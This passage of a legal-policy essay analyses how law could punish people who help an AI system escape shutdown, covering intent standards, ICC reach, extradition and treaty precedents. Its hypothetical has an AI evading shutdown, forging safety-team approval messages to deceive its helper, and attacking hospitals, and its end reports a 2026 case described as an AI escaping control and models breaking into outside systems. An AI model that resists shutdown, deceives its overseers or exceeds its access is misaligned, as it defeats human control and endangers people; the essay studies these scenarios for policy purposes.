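| Belief that the AI deserves freedom | No | Only after learning that it was killing people | Depends on whether the helper thought it might be dangerous |
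| Belief that open access makes the world safer | No | Only after learning that it was killing people | Disputed, because the helper thinks the risk is justified |
| Deception by the AI | No | No, if the helper believed a false account | No, unless the helper suspected the truth |
| Wish for catastrophe | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

Working for money or for a government makes little difference by itself. Payment does not change whether an engineer knows that the buyer will attack hospitals. An engineer who acts for a government cannot plead orders as a defence to genocide or crimes against humanity, because Article 33 of the Rome Statute treats orders to commit those crimes as manifestly unlawful.

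A helper who sincerely wants to free the AI could still be reckless. An engineer who had read the company's tests and believed the system might attack people would be aware of that risk, even if they also thought the system had a right to run. An engineer who honestly believed the system was harmless would be negligent at most.

Recklessness requires an *unjustified* risk, so the helper who supports open access can offer a defence. This helper might admit that the model could kill people but argue that leaving it with one company or government was more dangerous. A court would probably not let one employee decide that for everyone by taking the files, but it would be ruling on a policy question that experts dispute.

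Suppose the AI system had shown its helper forged messages in which the company's safety team approved a transfer to backup servers. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it removes the required mental element. The helper believed that the people responsible for the system had agreed to the transfer. The excuse would be weaker if the helper had noticed that the messages looked false and avoided learning the truth by not calling anyone.

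Article 30 leaves room for argument even about a helper who wants a catastrophe, who seems the easiest to convict. On its wording, someone who "means to cause" a death has intent, however unlikely the death was. But the *Bemba* judges described direct intent as both *knowing* that one's acts will bring about the crime and wanting it. A defence lawyer could argue that a helper who hoped for mass deaths but thought them unlikely did not have that knowledge. The argument would fail in most national courts, where a gunman who shoots someone dead from very far away, meaning to kill, is guilty of murder even if he was likely to miss.

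### A 5% chance of disaster

Suppose a helper wants no deaths but privately estimates a 5% chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people. The expected toll is 500,000 deaths (0.05 × 10,000,000). The helper is knowingly exposing millions of strangers to a level of risk that would stop almost anyone from boarding an aircraft. Under Article 30, however, the helper lacks intent, because a 5% chance is far below virtual certainty, even though that standard has no fixed percentage.

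The helper's position changes if the system starts killing people. A sympathiser who thought the risk was 5% in January but has read about the first deaths by March can no longer rely on that estimate. If the attacks are continuing, later deaths may be virtually certain, and Article 30 could cover the decision to keep the servers running from then on. If the system does all its damage in one night, the helper makes no such later decision.

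Some national laws would treat the 5% helper as a killer from the start. Just Security discusses the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. She had been warned repeatedly, the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about 30 times, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The state's supreme court held that second-degree murder required only awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. It did not protect her that the dogs were not legal persons, or that nobody could have predicted which neighbour they would attack. A prosecutor could describe the helper in much the same terms.

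It would be hard to prove that the helper had received a comparable warning. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people burned to death in a Pinto, even though prosecutors argued that executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous.

### The case for an endangerment offence

Several lawyers want to lower the mental threshold for harm involving AI. Coco suggests that states negotiating rules on AI could consider lower thresholds where necessary. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reject strict liability and would instead have judges treat military AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators". People who knowingly relied on these systems in ways that made unlawful results more likely could then be liable as accessories. This would avoid the problem of the missing human principal. But almost any use of a weapon makes some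 unlawful result more likely, so without a minimum level of risk, the test could cover nearly everyone involved.

A separate offence of endangerment would punish a person for knowingly creating a grave risk, whether or not anyone was hurt. Its supporters can point out that small risks accumulate. If 20 helpers each ran a separate copy of an AI system with an independent 5% chance of disaster, each could truthfully say that their own copy would probably do no harm, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

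An endangerment offence would also make liability depend less on luck. Two helpers who take the same risk are equally careless of other people's lives, yet under most homicide laws only the one whose system kills somebody has committed homicide. And if the law applies only after a disaster on this scale, it may be too late to deter anyone or hold a trial.

States could create such an offence without rewriting Article 30, which applies "unless otherwise provided". They could also put it in a separate treaty for national courts to enforce.

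### The case against it

The fairness objection is that convictions for core crimes carry an extraordinary stigma. ICC defendants include men accused of organising massacres, and a person who misjudged a risk has done something different in kind. As Coco notes, the drafters of international criminal law deliberately set the threshold high, and mere negligence generally falls below it. Strict liability would be worse for helpers, because courts could convict a person whom the AI had deceived. The fairness objection is much weaker against an endangerment offence in national law, where the name of the crime and the sentence could reflect the lesser blame.

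It is also unclear how a court would establish that the risk was really 5%. Engineers can estimate how often a fuel tank will rupture from crash tests and past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for escaped AI systems. The prosecutor would have to rely heavily on what the accused had said or written. Someone who honestly recorded a 5% risk might then go to prison while a colleague who avoided thinking about it went free.

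That would harm research. Safety teams need to write down what could go wrong, and some deliberately give models the chance to misbehave so they can study the result. If those records could be used as evidence of recklessness, company lawyers would advise staff to keep fewer of them. The offence might also reach far beyond helpers. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. If endangerment were defined crudely, it would cover many people who now build AI systems lawfully, and their survey answers would be evidence against them.

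French law offers one way to narrow the offence. Section 223-1 of the French Criminal Code punishes people who directly expose others to an immediate risk of death or serious injury, but only if they do so by deliberately breaking a specific safety duty set by law or regulation. Investigators also charged Lafarge under this section over its treatment of the Syrian workers. In 2021 the Court of Cassation overturned the decision to keep that charge because the lower court had applied French safety rules to people employed in Syria without establishing which country's law governed their work.

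A similar offence for AI would not apply to researchers who followed the rules, even if they spoke frankly about the dangers. It also would not yet apply to the sympathiser, because in most countries refusing the shutdown would not breach any such duty.

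## Arrest, extradition and trial

A prosecutor who could prove every part of the charge would still need the accused in court. The engineer in the example case probably still lives near the company, so local police can make the arrest. The sympathiser lives in a third country and the patients in a fourth, so somebody has to bring the sympathiser across a border. The ICC could issue a warrant and ask its members to enforce it, or the hospital state could ask the sympathiser's state for extradition.

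### Who falls within the ICC's reach

The ICC can try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes committed by nationals of member states anywhere, or by anyone on a member state's territory (van den Berg, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026). In the example case, the hospital state's membership would be enough to give the court jurisdiction.

The court has 125 members, but much of the AI industry is in non-member countries, which normally have no duty to arrest anyone for the court or send it evidence. The German broadcaster DW lists the United States, China and Russia among the states that have not joined, and most of the leading AI developers are in the first two. India, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have or are building large data centres, are not members either. France, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea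 are members. An engineer who stole weights from Mistral in Paris would therefore be in a member state, while one who stole them from OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco would not.

The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the prosecutor, even one in a country that has not joined the court. It has done so twice, for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria. The United States and China could each veto a referral that threatened their own engineers or companies.

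### Warrants and the states that ignore them

The ICC has no police force and does not hold trials without the accused. Member states have a legal obligation to arrest suspects and hand them over, as the court's president, Tomoko Akane, reminded the UN General Assembly (International Criminal Court, 2025).

Several members have ignored that obligation. In January 2025 Italian police arrested Osama Njeem, a Libyan police commander also known as Almasri, on an ICC warrant. Italy released him within days and flew him home on a government aircraft. In October 2025 the judges found that Italy had neither carried out the court's request nor raised any difficulties with it, according to 9Colonne's *ICC refers Italy to Assembly of Member States over Almasri case* (2026). Hungary received the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in April 2025 despite a warrant for his arrest. Human Rights Watch's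 *International Criminal Court Justice at Risk* (2025) also names Tajikistan, and *After the ICC Assembly, the elephants remain in the room* names Mongolia, both of which had received Vladimir Putin.

A state that refuses to arrest a suspect faces little more than criticism. The judges can report the state to the Assembly of States Parties, the annual meeting of the court's members, but the Assembly cannot fine or suspend it. In December 2025 the Assembly held its first full session on non-cooperation in 24 years. Elections at home may matter more. Hungary's previous government had announced that the country would leave the court, but in May 2026 a new parliament voted to stay, as Newsday (2026) reported.

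States have carried out other warrants. Germany arrested Khaled El Hishri, a former senior official at a Libyan prison. He was in the court's custody by 1 December 2025, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. Earlier that year the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, although it had left the court in 2019.

The University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* counts more than 60 arrest warrants since the court opened in 2002, with 32 suspects still at large in early 2026. It also counts 13 convictions, several of them for witness tampering, and four acquittals. According to the International Criminal Court's *The Court Today* (2024), as of June 2024 states had carried out 21 of 49 warrants, the court had withdrawn seven because the suspects had died, and 20 suspects were at large. These figures leave out secret warrants,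 which Akane said were "numerous", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rule of Law 'Routinely Challenged', Says ICC Head*.

Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, thinks it is politically unlikely that states would put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court. But he recommends that anyone drafting an AI treaty study the ICC's cooperation rules, because the data centre, the developer and the company may be in different countries. Italy and Hungary were bound by those rules and did not follow them, so a treaty that copied them would also need some penalty for states that refuse to cooperate.

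### American sanctions on the court

The United States began by sanctioning individual ICC officials. Such sanctions freeze a person's American assets and largely cut them off from banks that do business with the United States, as nearly all international banks do. The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer* reports that Akane, the court's president, was sanctioned in 2026 and that three judges had sued the Trump administration in June, arguing that the sanctions were unlawful.

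On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the court itself. According to Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, the sanctions cut the court off from American banks and technology companies and from the use of dollars, and give American companies and individuals six months to end their dealings with it. Eight governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, objected in a joint statement. The European Union could use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, though the Dutch foreign minister has called this the "nuclear option".

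The sanctions on the court take effect on 7 April 2027, but earlier measures have already disrupted its work. The 2026 Assembly met in The Hague instead of New York, and for 8 days instead of 11. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) attributes these changes to American sanctions on the court's elected officials, visa restrictions on some delegations and a bar on many civil society groups entering the United States.

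The sanctions will punish anyone who provides services to the court, so American technology companies have another reason to withhold evidence. A cloud company's lawyers might decide that handing over server logs was too close to providing a service, even if the company wanted the sympathiser caught.

The United States also wants the court to give up its power over nationals of non-member states. If the members agreed, the ICC could not try an American or Chinese engineer for deaths in a member state's hospitals. Van den Berg reported that members were unlikely to agree on reforms at the 2026 meeting.

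### Extradition from one state to another

National prosecutors catch far more people than the ICC does. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, contributed to the arrest or surrender of more than 4,443 suspects in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurojust reports 60% rise in cross-border crime cases since 2020*. Most of its work concerns ordinary cross-border crime, such as fraud and drug trafficking, where the law and habits of cooperation already exist.

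In the example case, the hospital state would charge the sympathiser and send an extradition request to the sympathiser's government. If it did not know where the sympathiser was, it could ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a red notice, a request for police elsewhere to find and provisionally arrest the suspect. In most countries a judge then decides whether the law allows the extradition, and a minister may make the final decision.

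The judge will usually start with dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both states, even if they call the offence by different names. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread by email, infected millions of computers around the world, and investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computer student in Manila. The Philippines then had no law against releasing a virus, so its prosecutors dropped the case and the United States could not have him extradited. The Philippine parliament passed a computer-crime law within weeks, but it did not apply to earlier acts.

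In the no-harm variant, the sympathiser would have much the same protection as de Guzman in any state where it was not a crime to keep an AI system running after a shutdown demand. Extradition would be easier in the mass-death variant, because every country punishes homicide in some form. The sympathiser's lawyers would argue over whether reckless killing is also a crime in the state that received the request when a machine chose the victims.

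Nationality can stop an extradition even when the offences match. Russia, China and Ukraine do not extradite their own citizens, and Germany does so only to other EU states and international courts. Britain and the United States generally do extradite theirs. If a state refuses, a treaty may require it to consider prosecuting the person itself, but a trial would still need an offence under its own law and a prosecutor willing to bring the case.

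Many extradition treaties also exclude political offences. Treason and espionage are the classic examples, and some courts extend the exception to ordinary crimes committed as part of a struggle against a government. The engineer believed that switching the model off was wrong, which is a political opinion in a broad sense, but the engineer defied a company, not a state. A helper who publicly disobeyed a government's shutdown order would have a better argument, but even an exception written into the treaty might not protect them. In 2021 a London judge held that Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, could not rely on the exception in the treaty between Britain and the United States, because Parliament had left it out of the Extradition Act.

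Prosecutors can weaken an extradition request by choosing the wrong charge. An espionage charge over stolen model weights may carry a longer sentence than trade-secret theft, but it gives the foreign court a reason to treat the case as political.

### Yaroslav Vasinskyi and Lauri Love

In July 2021 Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of the ransomware group REvil, attacked Kaseya, an American company whose software other firms use to manage their computers. The attack let the group lock the files of up to 1,500 businesses. Ukraine would not have extradited its own citizen. But in October 2021 he crossed into Poland, where police arrested him at the request of the United States, and Poland extradited him five months later. He pleaded guilty, and in 2024 an American court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million.

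The case succeeded because ransomware attacks are a crime in both Poland and the United States, Vasinskyi was not Polish, and he had left his home country. A sympathiser who never travelled would be much harder to reach. On the day the United States announced the charges against Vasinskyi, it also charged Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian, with similar attacks. Polyanin was in Russia and escaped arrest, but investigators seized $6.1 million that they traced to ransom payments.

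Lauri Love, a British activist, was accused of breaking into computers at the US Army, NASA and the Federal Reserve in 2012 and 2013. A judge approved his extradition in 2016, but the High Court in London overturned the decision in February 2018. It found that extradition would be oppressive because Love had severe depression and Asperger's syndrome and would probably try to kill himself in an American prison. It also applied the "forum bar", a British rule that lets a judge refuse extradition if much of the suspect's alleged conduct took place in Britain and a trial abroad would not be in the interests of justice.

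The judges said that Love should not escape prosecution and that British prosecutors should try to bring a case, but no British trial has followed. A British sympathiser who had paid for the servers and refused the shutdown from home could argue against extradition on the same grounds. Hacking was already a crime in Britain, but hosting an AI system is not, so if a judge refused extradition, Britain might have no offence to charge.

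### Officials and useful hackers

A helper who works for a government may have immunity. A serving president, prime minister or foreign minister is immune from arrest by another state, as the ICJ held in the *Arrest Warrant* case. Lower-ranking officials have a narrower immunity, which covers what they did for the state and continues after they leave office. An intelligence officer who copied the weights on orders could try to rely on this narrower immunity.

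The International Law Commission's 2022 draft rules would remove the narrower immunity, for official acts, in cases of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance, but not computer crimes. Governments still charge foreign intelligence officers with hacking, and some deny that immunity covers spying on their soil, but the officers rarely appear in court. The Rome Statute recognises no immunity for officials, though this helps only where the prosecutor can prove a core crime.

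Private hackers have no such immunity, but a government can shelter them in practice. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, over the theft of data on 500 million Yahoo accounts. They alleged that the officers had hired the hacker Alexsey Belan, who had been arrested in Europe at the request of the United States and then fled to Russia. The officers' unit was the FBI's official contact in Moscow for cybercrime and should have helped to arrest him.

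Russia has also bargained for hackers after their convictions. Switzerland extradited Vladislav Klyushin, who had traded shares using stolen company reports, and an American court sentenced him to nine years. In August 2024 he returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange, along with Roman Seleznev, who was serving 27 years for stealing payment-card data.

A person who controlled a highly capable AI system might be worth more to a government than either of them. A host state could secretly take the model, hire the sympathiser and deny knowing where the model or the sympathiser was.

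### Who stands trial under universal jurisdiction

National courts now try a steady number of people for core crimes committed abroad. The *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) by TRIAL International, a Swiss organisation that helps victims bring such cases, reports 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025. It counts 86 cases in total across 20 countries, while FIDH, a federation of human-rights groups that helped prepare the review, counts 91. The year before, FIDH counted 95 cases in 16 countries, including 36 new ones, and 27 convictions. The number of cases has not grown, although more countries are taking part.

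Despite the review's name, its figures include cases that a state could bring without universal jurisdiction because the suspect or the victim was its national, as TRIAL International explains. The list is also incomplete because many investigations are confidential.

The suspects whom states try usually have little protection. Roger Lumbala, a former Congolese rebel leader tried in Paris in November and December 2025, held no office and was in France, where police could arrest him. The legal scholar Máximo Langer found a similar pattern in *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction* (2011). Complaints had named more than a thousand people, but only 32 had stood trial, and 24 of those were Nazis, Rwandans or people from the former Yugoslavia. Langer argues that this is because governments prefer defendants whose own states will not defend them and whom most other states already condemn.

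The sympathiser would fit only the first half of that description, and only if no government wanted the model. All the cases in the review concern established international crimes.

### Whether prosecution would help

Prosecuting people who helped release a model would not delete the copies others have. Vasinskyi was sentenced almost three years after his attack. To prevent harm, the offence has to deter people from helping or give the police powers they can use while the system is still running.

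There is some evidence that cybercrime law deters people. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studied attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working, comparing 106 countries between 2004 and 2008. It found that enforcing the Budapest Convention reduced these attacks by at least 11.8%, but countries that had joined and opted out of parts of its international cooperation saw no similar fall. It also found signs that attackers had moved to other targets. This would be a serious problem with AI because a copy of a system in a country without the law is as dangerous as one anywhere else.

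Trials seem to reduce cybercrime less than disruption does. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied the market for websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with website seizures cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. The customers were often young people spending a few dollars, so the result may not apply to an engineer risking a career and a long prison sentence.

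The evidence on international trials is weaker. *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons, 2016) found that governments in countries with recent civil wars killed fewer civilians after joining the court, and that rebel groups seeking recognition also showed some restraint. But a government that joins may already have decided to behave better, and statistical controls cannot fully rule that out. No comparable study covers crimes committed with computers. Chatham House recommends building a database of prosecutions for international crimes committed by cyber means.

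Insiders are probably the easiest helpers to deter. The company knows their names, its systems may record what they download, and most of them live in countries with competent police. Criminologists have found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so logging every transfer of weights would make even a modest penalty more effective. An engineer who thinks that switching off the model amounts to killing it may be willing to go to prison, but the threat of prosecution could still discourage the colleague whose password the engineer needs or the friend who would otherwise rent the servers.

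A host who has already taken the weights is harder to deter, but a criminal offence would still give police grounds to intervene. Police generally need to suspect a crime before they can obtain a warrant to search a data centre, seize its machines or freeze a bank account. If hosting the system were an offence, police in the server state could act in the no-harm variant, even before catching the sympathiser. Otherwise, they might have to wait until the system attacked somebody.

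In February 2024 police from ten countries used such powers against LockBit, another ransomware group. They seized 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, but made only two arrests. The group used backup servers to get back online within a week, although its reputation among other criminals had suffered. An AI system with a spare copy could likewise return, though a supporter whose accounts were frozen would have trouble paying for the hardware to run it.

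Severe penalties could also discourage cooperation. A sympathiser who expected 20 years in prison regardless would have little reason to give up the administrator passwords after the first hospital failed. Prosecutors in many countries can offer a lighter sentence for cooperation, and a law against hosting could include the same offer for anyone who shut the system down and revealed where the other copies were. If the sympathiser accepted while the hospitals were still under attack, the offer might save more patients than a conviction would.

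## Negotiations that produced a treaty crime

If the sympathiser's state has no law against hosting an escaped AI system, a treaty could require it to pass one. Governments have accepted such duties before. The United Nations lists 19 worldwide legal instruments on terrorism, including amendments and protocols, and most of them require states to punish one kind of act and to extradite or prosecute anyone suspected of it. States took a little over two years each to agree on the treaties against aircraft hijacking and attacks on ships, but more than eight years to agree on the one against nuclear terrorism.

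### Aircraft hijacking

Hijackings were rare until the late 1960s. A history published by the Commonwealth of Nations counts 67 between 1930 and 1967, then 35 in 1968 and 87 in 1969. Many of the hijackers in the United States wanted to go to Cuba, while others wanted publicity. *The MS Achille Lauro Hijacking* (Haines, 2021) traces the political hijackings to July 1968, when the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine seized an El Al flight from Rome to Tel Aviv. States had signed a treaty in Tokyo in 1963 to help captains regain control of hijacked planes, but it did not require them to punish the hijackers.

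In September 1968 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, asked for a study of hijacking. Representatives of thirteen states wrote a first draft of a treaty in Montreal in 1969, and ICAO's legal committee wrote a second. In September 1970 the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine blew up three airliners on the ground in the Jordanian desert. A conference at The Hague adopted the treaty that December, and it took effect ten months later.

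Governments could not agree on who was a terrorist, so they outlawed the seizure of aircraft whatever the motive. Haines points out that the word "terrorism" appears nowhere in the convention. Governments also disagreed about what should happen to a hijacker who landed in another country. The Soviet Union, which some hijackers were trying to leave, wanted compulsory return, while other governments wanted to keep the right to grant asylum. Under the compromise in Article 7, a state may refuse to extradite a suspect, but it must then send the case to its own prosecutors.

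Article 1 of the *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (1970) covers a person on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully seizes or controls it, or attempts to, by force, threats or other intimidation. It also covers accomplices who are on board, but not someone on the ground who paid for the tickets and guns. In a 2010 protocol, states extended the offence to people who organise a hijacking or knowingly help a hijacker avoid arrest, and to seizing a plane "by any technological means". An AI treaty that copied the 1970 wording too closely would not cover the sympathiser in the example case, who resembles the person on the ground.

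About 185 states have joined the Hague Convention, but it is hard to say how many hijackings it has prevented. American airports began screening every passenger in January 1973, and the following month Cuba and the United States agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. Hijackings in the United States fell sharply that year. The screening and the agreement with Cuba, which many hijackers wanted to reach, probably contributed more to the decline than the convention did.

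### Attacks on ships

In October 1985 four members of the Palestine Liberation Front boarded the Italian cruise liner *Achille Lauro* disguised as tourists, planning to land in Israel and attack its military. According to Haines, a crew member apparently found them cleaning their weapons as the ship left Alexandria, so they seized the ship and demanded the release of about 50 Palestinian prisoners. After Syria refused to let the ship dock, they killed Leon Klinghoffer, an elderly American who used a wheelchair, and threw his body overboard. Egypt ended the hijacking by promising the gunmen a flight out of the country. US Navy fighters forced their plane to land in Sicily, and Italian courts later sentenced them to up to 30 years in prison.

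President Reagan called the seizure piracy, and American arrest warrants charged the hijackers with it. But an attack by a ship's own passengers is not piracy, and Haines points out that the ship was also in Egyptian waters. Italy had jurisdiction because the ship flew its flag. Even so, the hijackers might well have escaped trial if the fighter jets had not intercepted their plane.

Governments reacted within weeks. In November 1985, the assembly of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, backed an American proposal for preventive measures, according to IMO's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*. The following March, experts met in California to discuss a response. Haines, then a naval officer, argued there for concentrating on acts that endanger ships and ignoring the attackers' motives. The participants reached the same conclusion, because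 debating the meaning of terrorism would have delayed an agreement or, more likely, prevented one.

In November 1986 Austria, Egypt and Italy proposed a convention with a rule against letting people like the gunmen go, as Egypt itself had done when it put them on a plane. A conference in Rome adopted the treaty in March 1988, and it took effect four years later. By 2021 more than 166 states had joined, including the flag states of about 95% of the world's merchant tonnage.

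The 1988 convention makes it an offence to seize a ship by force or threats, to attack people on board, or to damage the ship or its cargo, among other acts. It doesn't require a second ship, a private motive or an attack on the high seas. Attacks and damage count only if they are likely to endanger the ship's safe navigation, but a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the ship was wrecked. The no-harm variant of the example case also involves danger without injury, though nobody in it uses force.

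The treaty does not create universal jurisdiction, and a navy generally still needs the flag state's consent to board a foreign ship. But Haines considers the treaty's duty to extradite or prosecute stronger than the law of piracy, which mostly lets each state decide whether to do so.

A protocol adopted in 2005 extended the treaty to people who transport dangerous cargo or fugitives. Someone who knowingly carries a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon by ship commits an offence even without wanting anyone to use it. Carrying equipment, software or technology that could contribute significantly to making or delivering such a weapon is an offence only if the carrier also intends it to be used for that purpose.

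Model weights are more like the software than the weapon. The same model might help a doctor with a diagnosis or break into a hospital's network, and someone who knows it could do harm may not want it to. Under the protocol's approach, that knowledge alone would not be enough to convict the sympathiser.

### Nuclear terrorism

Russia proposed a treaty on nuclear terrorism in the late 1990s, although no terrorist had ever set off a nuclear weapon. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left nuclear material poorly guarded, and in 1995 Chechen separatists had placed a container of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park.

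Russia set out its reasons in an explanatory note that the United Nations circulated in 1998. Nuclear components had gone missing more than once, and individuals and gangs had threatened to use nuclear capabilities they claimed to have. A few people with light weapons could cause panic by attacking a nuclear plant, even if they did little damage. Russia wanted the law in place before a disaster, and thought the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material did too little to stop an attack or deal with its consequences.

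The UN General Assembly had set up a committee on terrorism treaties in December 1996. In February 1998 the committee went through Russia's 20 articles and considered whether to turn them into a protocol to an existing treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Delegates complained that the definition of the crime was both too wide and too narrow, according to a meeting summary also held by FAS. They wanted it to include radioactive substances other than nuclear material, and the final text does. A working group held 13 more meetings that autumn under the Canadian lawyer Philippe Kirsch, according to a United Nations report. He had also chaired the talks on attacks on ships.

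Delegates settled most of the text fairly quickly but could not agree on how to treat governments' existing nuclear weapons. Inside Justice's *UN Adopts Nuclear Terrorism Treaty* describes amendments from Cuba and Pakistan on the use of such weapons by governments and armed forces. The United States and Cuba also proposed opposing amendments on the peaceful use of nuclear material. Some states without nuclear weapons feared that leaving armies out of the treaty would imply that a government's nuclear threats were lawful. The nuclear powers would not accept a text that judged their arsenals, and the treaty stalled for years.

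Article 4 broke the deadlock without settling the dispute. It excludes the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict and the official duties of a state's military, to the extent that other international law governs them. States had already accepted the same wording in a 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings. The article adds that this exclusion does not make unlawful acts lawful, and that the convention does not address "in any way" whether states may use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and the United States withdrew their amendments. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2005), the committee finished the text on 1 April 2005.

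The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus twelve days later, as The Washington Times (2005) reported. OECD NEA's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* lists 127 parties and says the convention entered into force in July 2007. More than a third of UN members have still not joined. At a 2026 event recorded in the United Nations' *Promoting the universalization and effective implementation of the International Convention*, a speaker presented a study that found the reasons were mainly practical, such as officials being unfamiliar with the treaty, rather than political opposition.

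### The nuclear wording and the example case

The nuclear convention is the closest existing model for an offence of helping an AI system escape, because it allows states to prosecute people before anyone is hurt. Article 2 makes it an offence to possess radioactive material unlawfully and intentionally, with the intent to cause death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment.

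| Words in the nuclear convention | Facts in the example case | Would the words carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| "Possesses" | The engineer copied the weights, and the sympathiser controls the servers that hold them | Yes |
| "Unlawfully" | The engineer had no permission | Only where a law says who may hold the weights |
| "Radioactive material" | The weights of a highly capable model | No, the treaty would need a new definition |
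| "Intent to cause death or serious bodily injury" | Neither person wanted anyone hurt | Yes, but both people would be acquitted |
| "Intent to compel" a person, organisation or state | Both wanted to prevent a shutdown | Yes, but only for someone who applied pressure |
| A duty to prosecute or extradite "without exception whatsoever" | The sympathiser travels to a fifth country | Yes |

Defining the dangerous material would be much harder for AI. Article 1 of the nuclear convention names particular isotopes, and a laboratory can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched. No comparable measurement shows whether a model is dangerous. A treaty could set a threshold for the computing power used in training or for performance in hacking tests, but developers keep getting more capability from less computing power, so states would have to update the threshold often. Otherwise the treaty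 might miss dangerous smaller models while still covering older ones that were no longer unusually capable.

The convention also requires states to make seized radioactive material harmless. A state could make a seized copy of the weights harmless by deleting it, but that would not affect copies elsewhere.

The requirement of harmful intent distinguishes terrorists from the people who use radioactive material every day in hospitals, factories and universities. Model weights also have many lawful users. If an AI treaty dropped the requirement in order to reach people who help an AI out of sympathy, it would need another way to protect lawful users, such as requiring proof that the accused defied a shutdown order.

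The wording on compulsion comes close to the example case. It is an offence to use radioactive material with the intent to make a person, an organisation or a state do something or refrain from doing it. The engineer wanted a company to refrain from switching off a model, but acted secretly and put no pressure on the company. A sympathiser who threatened to let the system attack hospitals unless the company dropped its demand would fit the wording much better.

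Two other provisions would make it easier to prosecute someone who helped an AI system out of principle. Article 6 requires states to ensure that political, philosophical or ideological considerations cannot justify the offences. Article 15 prevents a state from refusing extradition solely because it considers the offence political. With similar clauses in an AI treaty, the engineer's belief that the shutdown was wrong would be no defence, and the sympathiser could not avoid extradition by presenting the hosting as a protest.

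The 1980 convention on nuclear material, which had 165 parties by May 2025, is a better model in one respect. It requires states to punish the theft of nuclear material whatever the thief wanted it for. It also covers unauthorised possession that is *likely* to cause death or serious injury, even if the holder wishes nobody harm. A similar rule against stealing weights would reach the engineer in all three versions of the example. A similar rule on possession might reach a sympathiser who kept the servers running after the first attack, but not one who had privately estimated a 5% chance of disaster, because that chance is too low to count as likely.

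### What made agreement possible

All three treaties outlaw acts that are fairly easy to describe, such as taking over an aircraft or possessing plutonium in order to kill people, and none of them defines terrorism. Negotiators have not agreed on a general treaty on terrorism, because it would have to define the term. An AI treaty could likewise outlaw specific acts without defining "loss of control".

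Each treaty also leaves out some of the things that governments do themselves.

| Treaty | From the first formal step to adoption | State activity left out |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hijacking, 1970 | 2 years and 3 months | Aircraft in military, customs or police service |
| Attacks on ships, 1988 | 2 years and 4 months | Warships, and state ships in use as naval auxiliaries or for customs or police work |
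| Nuclear terrorism, 2005 | 8 years and 4 months | Armed forces in armed conflict, and military forces on official duties, where other international law governs them |

A military exemption would be harder to apply to AI than to ships. A warship looks different from a cruise liner, but an army and a private company may use the same model on the same kind of server. The nuclear convention counts civilians who support a state's armed forces as part of those forces if they are under formal command, control and responsibility. If an AI treaty copied that definition, a government that wanted an escaped model could try to protect someone who helped it by putting them under military command, much as a licence once protected a privateer. That definition would not cover an intelligence agency outside the armed forces, so governments would probably ask for a wider exemption.

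It also helped that aviation and shipping each had a UN agency where governments already worked together on technical rules. The nuclear draft instead went to the General Assembly, where the same delegates were arguing about terrorism in general. No UN agency has a comparable responsibility for AI.

Recent attacks gave governments a reason to negotiate the treaties on aircraft and ships quickly. The nuclear treaty followed no nuclear attack and took more than three times as long. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the danger seem more real, but delegates took another three and a half years to settle the argument over states' weapons. A shock in another area may therefore keep a negotiation going without resolving its main dispute.

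### Whether July 2026 was a comparable shock

The break-in at Hugging Face had some of the same effect as the first political hijackings, because it turned a danger that researchers had long discussed into a real event. Observers told Booth it was the first real-world case of an AI system escaping control. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, so the problem was not confined to OpenAI. In a report carried by ABC News, experts called for more dialogue between the United States and China, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, said that heeding the warning would probably require "global collaboration".

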